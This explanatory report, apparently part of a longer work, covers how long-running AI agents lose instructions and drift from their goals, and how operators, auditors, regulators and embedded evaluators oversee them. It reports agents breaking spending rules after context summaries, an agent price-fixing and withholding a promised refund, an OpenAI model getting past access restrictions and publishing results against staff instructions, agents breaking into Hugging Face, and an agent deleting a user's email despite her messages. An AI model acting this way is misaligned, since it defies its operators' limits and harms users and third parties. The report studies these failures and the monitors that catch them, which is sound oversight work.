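Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real programming sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Overall, the summaries kept 81 per cent of the instructions, compared with 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' study. The lower figure comes mostly from smaller models, and from rules placed in long histories that were often assembled from unrelated conversations, so it probably overstates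 the problem for current products.

A summary can also change a request. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the next step as sending the list of films, so the agent sent every title it had found.

Where an operator puts a rule makes a large difference to whether an agent keeps following it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with rules such as a $100 limit on purchases. None broke a rule while it was in their context, but after a deliberately severe compaction they did so in 30 per cent of cases. In a smaller test, rules in the system message, which the software preserved word for word, survived completely. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules came from a user's message and by 45 points when they came from stored memory.

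One remedy is to keep the rules out of the summary and add them back after every compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's main tests. A similar method preserved over 90 per cent of the rules in controlled tests by Wang and colleagues.

### Memories that no longer apply

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose the museum's agent records that the shop manager likes to save money, and later chooses the cheapest insurance for a valuable loan. The note is accurate, but the manager never meant it to apply to insurance. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 situations of roughly this kind. Irrelevant preferences in memory led to worse tool settings in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for neutral memories. The researchers refined the situations to provoke the fault, so it is probably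 rarer in ordinary use.

Agents can also store procedures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents reusing a procedure after the goal or environment it worked for has changed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents can pick up shortcuts from their records of past successes. In one of its tests, models that had behaved safely without memory sometimes behaved unsafely once they had such records. An operator that tests an agent only with an empty memory therefore can't be sure how it will behave after six months of operation.

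### Pressure from the surroundings

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models manage a simulated investment fund. The operator told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent traded shares each quarter while receiving news articles and emails that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch.

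The drift score was the drop, under pressure, in the share of the budget that went to suitable companies. An agent that put 80 per cent into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure would score 0.2. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimise emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

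Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones. Further tests suggested that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour and that this mattered more than the length of the history, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

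Arike and colleagues' main result does not hold for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. Their instruction was more explicit, but GPT-4o mini still drifted under it, so the models themselves had improved. Arike and colleagues had warned that their simulation was too simple for comparing future models.

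More realistic pressure can still lead agents to abandon a standing instruction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave agents 12 programming tasks and a standing instruction, for example to put speed ahead of repeated security checks. The code contained comments in favor of the opposite. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed instruction in every run, although two other models rarely did. Testing only the first task would have missed most of this drift. Such drift can be a problem even for people who favor security, because the operator may have had a good reason to choose speed, and anyone able to edit the comments could influence the agent.

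### A new model under the same instruction

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering, even though users had not changed their instructions, so OpenAI withdrew it within days. Businesses can often keep using a fixed version of a model, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so a goal meant to run for years will probably outlast the first model assigned to it.

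The closest experimental evidence on such a replacement comes from Menon and colleagues. They let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then handed its history to another model for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted pressure on their own, continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its reasoning mode, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department, where the choices were simpler. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. Even so, an operator that changes models should test the new one with the old one's history.

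The researchers also changed the instruction halfway through a run, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An operator could therefore follow a careful procedure for revising an objective and the agent might still not act on the change.

### Running a shop

The testing company Andon Labs introduced a longer trial called Vending-Bench in February 2025. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with cash and stock worth about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried finished with $844. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. The collapses showed no clear link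 to when the agent's context filled up.

Later models have largely overturned the finding that agents can't stay coherent for so long. In a harder version of the test covering a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so both were still far from running the business well.

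Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It recruited competitors into price-fixing and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. This was not goal drift, because the agent kept to its goal but neglected what the goal left out. This problem may get worse as agents become more persistent.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. At one point it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. The shop's worth fell from $1,000 to under $800 during the month.

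Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, better tools and compulsory checks before quoting a price had mostly ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic also added a second agent as manager, but the manager approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers generously as it refused. The same month, Wall Street Journal journalists reported persuading a similar agent to give away its stock, at a loss of more than $1,000. The Vending-Bench profits are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform when people try to trick it.

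### When acceptable steps add up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes kept looking for a way forward where earlier models would have given up and returned to the user. In one case, staff had told it to share its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results openly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past restrictions meant to prevent outside access.

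OpenAI paused internal use. Its existing controls mostly judged actions one at a time, and it concluded that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. For example, an agent that manages files may routinely copy a record, change its format and send a message. Whether those steps together leak information depends on which record it was and who received the message.

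OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. By the date of the report, several weeks later, it had observed no serious evasion of the safeguards.

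This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the monitor missed something or interrupted harmless work. The set of repeated situations was small, and the model might have behaved differently the second time even without new safeguards. Still, the reasoning fits other research. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that goal drift is hard to spot as it happens because it builds up from actions that each seem plausible, and that a check at the end may come after much wasted effort.

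### Mandates with an end date

A standing goal can stay in force because nobody remembers to withdraw it. Several proposals would instead treat an agent's authority as a *mandate*, a written permission with limits and an expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, includes a simple version for shopping, in which a customer signs a description of what the agent may buy and sets when the permission ends. A mandate for the museum shop might look like this.

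| Part | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the shop stocked and profitable over the season | The owner checks it against results |
| Spending | At most $500 an order and $3,000 a week | The payment card |
| Scope | Approved suppliers only, no contracts longer than a month | The purchasing software |
| Owner | The shop manager, with a named deputy | The museum's director |
| Expiry | After 13 weeks | Software withdraws the agent's access |

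The weekly limit is necessary because an agent could place 20 orders of $500 in a day without breaking the per-order limit. It also caps what the museum can spend before the next renewal at $39,000 (13 weeks at $3,000). The card has to enforce the limit because an agent can lose track of a limit that exists only in its instructions, as Chen's purchasing test showed.

At renewal, the owner should compare what the agent did with what the museum wants now, and either sign a new mandate or let the old one lapse. Renewal can become a formality, especially if one manager has 40 mandates to sign in one afternoon. Expiry can do damage if the agent stops with deliveries on the way and invoices unpaid. The agent should therefore stop taking on new work some days before its mandate expires and give a person a list of unfinished business.

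People who deal with an agent need to know whose it is. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, which could link to information such as its incident history. A supplier that received a strange order from the museum's agent could then find out whom to call. However, identifiers can reveal commercial or personal information, and people who use agents for fraud have good reason to avoid them.

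A log should also record which goal was in force when the agent acted. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes software that checks each proposed action against written policies and stores the policy version it applied, so that an investigator can later rerun the request under the old rules. In 60,000 artificial cases, the software allowed no prohibited actions. In 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, it was more cautious than two human judges, and a language model agreed with the judges more closely than the software did. For a long-running agent, the log should also keep the summaries and memories that the model received, because the agent may be working from a summary that omits part of the goal on file.

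### Official guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before use, and choose checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action, such as when that action is hard to reverse. It also recommends testing, gradual release, monitoring and user training. Under the framework, organisations and the people in them remain accountable for what their agents do.

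In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper to consult on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and trace their actions back to a person. The paper sets no requirements. Neither the launch announcement nor the paper specifies how long an agent may pursue a goal before someone renews it.

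### Approving every action or reviewing at intervals

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify how closely people must watch an agent. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, argues for a recorded decision on every consequential action, because reading, exporting and deleting data may each be harmless alone but harmful in sequence. The post also promotes an open-source monitoring tool. Remy Wehrung replied that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every keystroke, and that an overseer should first ask why the agent had all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, answered that software could assess every action and send only a small share to a person, but neither he nor Wehrung gave figures on the workload.

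Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but it is hard to keep reading closely when the answer is nearly always yes. In February, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the work, though programmers can check and undo an agent's work more easily than most people can.

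Suppose an agent takes 600 actions a day and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes 16 hours and 40 minutes over a five-day week, and 20 seconds is too short to consider where a sequence of actions is leading. If only six actions a day are hard to undo, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each of those and an hour a week reading a sample of complete sequences, or three and a half hours a week in total. This works only if someone has correctly identified the six, and if outside limits or an automated monitor can stop a harmful sequence among the other 594.

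Periodic review is the right time to ask whether an agent's goal still makes sense, but it comes too late to prevent fast damage. Yue's agent kept deleting her email for several minutes despite her messages. If the email software itself had required her approval for deletions, the agent could not have deleted anything without it, even after losing her instruction.

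## Who carries out oversight, how often, and with what results

A museum shop manager who renews an agent's mandate every 13 weeks is overseeing the agent. If she signs the renewal without reading it, only the museum's director is likely to notice. Larger systems have more layers of oversight, from the engineers on duty to judges.

### The layers

| Layer | What it can see | What it can order | Who pays it |
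|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the system | Code, logs and experiments | Changes its managers allow, and usually an emergency stop | The operator |
| Internal reviewers | Most internal records, if they know what to ask for | Often a delay to a launch, otherwise only a report to senior managers | The operator |
| Board | Mostly summaries that managers prepare | New objectives, budgets and managers | The operator |
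| Outside auditors | Whatever a contract or law lets them see | Nothing, though they can give opinions and recommendations | Usually the operator |
| Regulators | Whatever they can legally demand | Fines, changes or a halt, depending on the law | Taxpayers, or fees from the industry |
| Courts | Evidence the parties produce | Compensation, changes or a halt | Taxpayers and the parties |
| Researchers | Public data, and whatever the operator or the law opens to them | Nothing, though they can publish | Universities, charities and research funders |

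The people who know a system best tend to depend most on its operator. Facebook's data scientists could not reduce the weight given to angry reactions on their own, while officials could mislead the independent Ombudsman who examined Robodebt.

Laws can make internal overseers more independent and give outside ones more access. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to have a compliance department separate from the teams that run the service. The department's head reports directly to the company's top management body and can't be dismissed without its approval. Since October 2025, researchers who study risks to society have also been able to apply for these platforms' internal data, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. Before then, they mostly relied on data collected through browser extensions or shared voluntarily by the platforms.

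### Calendar, event or permanent presence

Overseers can come on a fixed date, after something has happened, or stay all the time.

A fixed calendar makes reviews hard to postpone and lets people compare one year with the next. But if a fault can begin on any day, it will run for six months on average before a yearly audit starts. The public may wait longer for the results. The largest platforms had to complete their first DSA risk assessments in August 2023, and most people could not read them until November 2024. An operator that knows the audit date can also tidy up its system beforehand.

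An *event-triggered* review concentrates effort where something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The researchers planned to spend two days but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

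Event-triggered reviews miss slow harms, such as local newspapers' gradual loss of readers, because no single event prompts a review. They also depend on outsiders learning of the event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the allegation is right, outsiders had a chance to investigate very few of those incidents.

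Overseers with a *permanent presence* can catch problems while they develop. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the checks outsiders used to make shortly before a model's release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

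Overseers who stay at one operator for years can become too friendly with the people they watch, and they see only that operator. A team that visits several can compare them, as METR did in a one-month pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each timing covers some of what the others miss, so a large operator probably needs all three. A smaller operator could manage with a yearly review and a list of events that prompt an extra review, as long as someone outside the team can add to the list.

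### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, children and people's mental health. The company must consider how its recommendation system contributes to these risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

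An outside firm then audits whether the company has met its obligations. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it related services in the previous year. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The European Commission supervises the process and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

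In 2026 the Commission used these powers against features designed to keep people scrolling. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that on 6 February the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could put users into "autopilot mode". The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram.

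Further findings, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's "For You" feed. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess how the feed can lead people from one video about weight loss or depression to many more. TikTok had added a "not interested" button, which the Commission considers ineffective. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos and to give more weight to preferences people state. TikTok says the findings distort how its platform works.

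That demand is unusual because it concerns the system's objective. Most regulators check whether an operator followed a procedure or used forbidden data, as the RealPage monitor will. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024, and all these findings are still preliminary. Meanwhile, TikTok has continued its yearly assessments and kept the features the Commission objects to.

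Building feeds from stated preferences may not help. In Milli and colleagues' study, such feeds were calmer but more one-sided. Someone with an eating disorder may also say she wants more videos about dieting.

### Other recurring duties

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must write a monitoring plan before it sells the system and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. Much of the data has to come from customers. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications can't see whom an employer hires unless the employer tells it.

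The Act leaves most of this checking to the provider. An authority can ask for the plan, and the provider must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. But a gradual decline might not count as an incident, so an outsider could easily miss it. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover.

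A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires American federal agencies to oversee "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. By April 2026 agencies had to test these systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and give people a way to contest decisions. The impact assessment must include a review by someone who did not develop the system and a schedule for repeating the assessment.

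An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, can waive them. The budget office tracks the waivers but doesn't test the systems, so oversight depends largely on whether agency officials are willing to tell their colleagues to stop using a system.

An Illinois law, SB 315, will instead require large developers of advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. As with the DSA's audits, the law's success will depend on details such as who selects the auditors and what they are allowed to see.

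### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 two AI companies promised outside experts a more permanent presence. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that such experts work inside AI companies with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

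Amodei compared these *embedded evaluators* to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that the comparison leaves out the examiners' main power. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, explains that examiners can tell a bank to end an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers. An embedded evaluator can only investigate and report. Hill thought evaluators look a lot like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore them.

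The negotiations that followed were therefore mainly about the right to publish. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, mainly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The two sides' interests conflicted because information about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

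On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the METR team at Anthropic with the Apollo team at OpenAI. The first column draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the second mostly on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

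| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others after OpenAI is told |
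| Publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree about what to withhold | METR can object publicly without revealing the information | Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

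Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, is at an early stage of its work, which it is doing through its AI business, Faculty.

Under OpenAI's other three arrangements, METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will help analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the Goodfire arrangement looks like contract work.

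Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve research team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in its announcement that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

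Anthropic has given one team roughly what it promised, and OpenAI has started four narrower pilots, but neither company has given an outsider the power to stop anything.

An earlier project, in which METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, gives some idea of what such access can produce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated scores on a capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

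In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed on one important point, because it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could not easily have provided that second opinion itself.

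Readers can't check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

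### What has happened under older audit laws

Some oversight arrangements are too new to have a record, but others have been running for years. The best studied of these is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen job candidates must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

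The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group. If the software advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and still comply, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. The others were not necessarily breaking New York City's Local Law 144, which covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their software does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

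*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who work in or study auditing, found that the law did not clearly define which software it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software companies and employers had therefore largely worked out for themselves what the law meant.

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

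Complaints were unlikely to work well here because rejected candidates rarely know that software screened them. These studies measure whether employers publish audits, but nobody seems to have shown whether the law made hiring fairer or less fair.

There is less evidence on the first DSA audits, most of which were done by accounting and consulting firms. Before the audit reports came out, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that such firms might replace ambitious technical testing with standard checklists and subcontracting. In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups reviewed the first round of risk assessments, which the auditors were checking. It found that companies wrote little about risks from the design of their recommendation systems and gave little evidence that their safeguards worked.

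The Commission has since reached much the same view of TikTok, so yearly audits evidently did not settle the matter. TikTok's auditors were not necessarily careless, because they and the Commission may have applied different standards or had different evidence.

*Consent orders*, in which a company accepts long-term supervision to settle a case, have the longest record. In 2012 Facebook agreed with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. In its report on the two years to February 2017, the accounting firm PwC concluded that the company's controls were effective. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users. The public found out in 2018, and as many as 87 million people may have been affected.

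Megan Gray, a lawyer who studied assessments under FTC orders, pointed out in 2018 that assessors often relied on what the company's managers told them. Twitter accepted a 20-year FTC order in 2011. The FTC later alleged that from 2013 to 2019 the company had used phone numbers collected for security to target advertisements, and Twitter paid $150 million in 2022.

The orders did allow the FTC to fine companies for breaking them, whereas it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken its order. Its new order created an independent privacy committee on the board and let the FTC approve the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several weaknesses in the company's programme, so the stronger rules may have produced more candid reports.

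### Why oversight weakens

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company that pays it. The best test of a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For about half of the 473 plants in a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a random sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and these plants cut their pollution.

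The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered most. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a feed harms teenagers. But random assignment and central payment would work for software audits too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it thinks a shared fund or the government should pay for such work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and an open letter from evaluators opposes other significant business ties of this kind. METR takes no money from the large AI companies but gets free access to their models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

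Vague standards are easy to pass because terms such as "systemic risk" and "substantially assist" can each mean several things, and the company usually gets to interpret them first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert the company during internal use. A single serious example would refute it. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach improves decisions. Companies could also choose claims that are easy to defend, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

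Oversight teams also lose people. If 15 per cent of a team leaves each year, 44 per cent of the original members remain after five years and only 4 per cent after 20, the length of an FTC order. At Knight Capital, the forgotten feature that caused the losses had been out of use for nine years. A changelog like the one in a Reward Report helps newcomers, as does a few months' overlap with the previous overseer. Some turnover is useful, though. The DSA limits auditors to ten years so that they don't get too close to the company, even though their knowledge is lost when they leave.

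Most overseers also depend on the operator for data. METR and Redwood noticed the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts, but a less experienced team might not have. Overseers can reduce this dependence by collecting some data themselves, for example through volunteers' browsers or test accounts, and comparing it with the operator's figures. They can also talk to staff, if staff feel safe doing so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would make such disputes less likely.

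A system can pass review every year without anyone asking whether it should still have the same goal. For example, PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls, and New York's auditors calculate ratios for whatever the hiring software was built to predict. An expiry date, like the one on the lung board's emergency change, forces a board to reconsider the goal. A milder proposal is to have the board state in writing, every two or three years, whether it would choose the same goal today and what evidence would change its mind. Boards may well copy out their previous answer, but that would be harder if an outside researcher or a group of affected people had to respond in public.

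### Cost and delay

Oversight takes money and time, which burdens some of the people it was meant to help. Hill points out that constant supervision of banks is expensive, which can protect large banks from smaller competitors, and that it has not prevented major bank failures. An audit that costs €1 million is trivial for a company with €10 billion in revenue but could close one with €5 million. A hospital that waits four months for approval of a better sepsis model will miss some cases the model would have caught.

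Companies can also fairly ask for some delay in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its principles for outside assessors, asks for time to fix problems before a report appears. Security researchers have long given software companies similar time, because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. The delay needs a deadline, or the company can keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

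Regulators can match the burden of oversight to the size of the operator and the harm it could do, as the DSA does with its threshold of 45 million users. They can also choose carefully what to inspect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and her colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator had already been inspecting the plants it suspected of being the worst, so most of the extra inspections went to plants with less to find.
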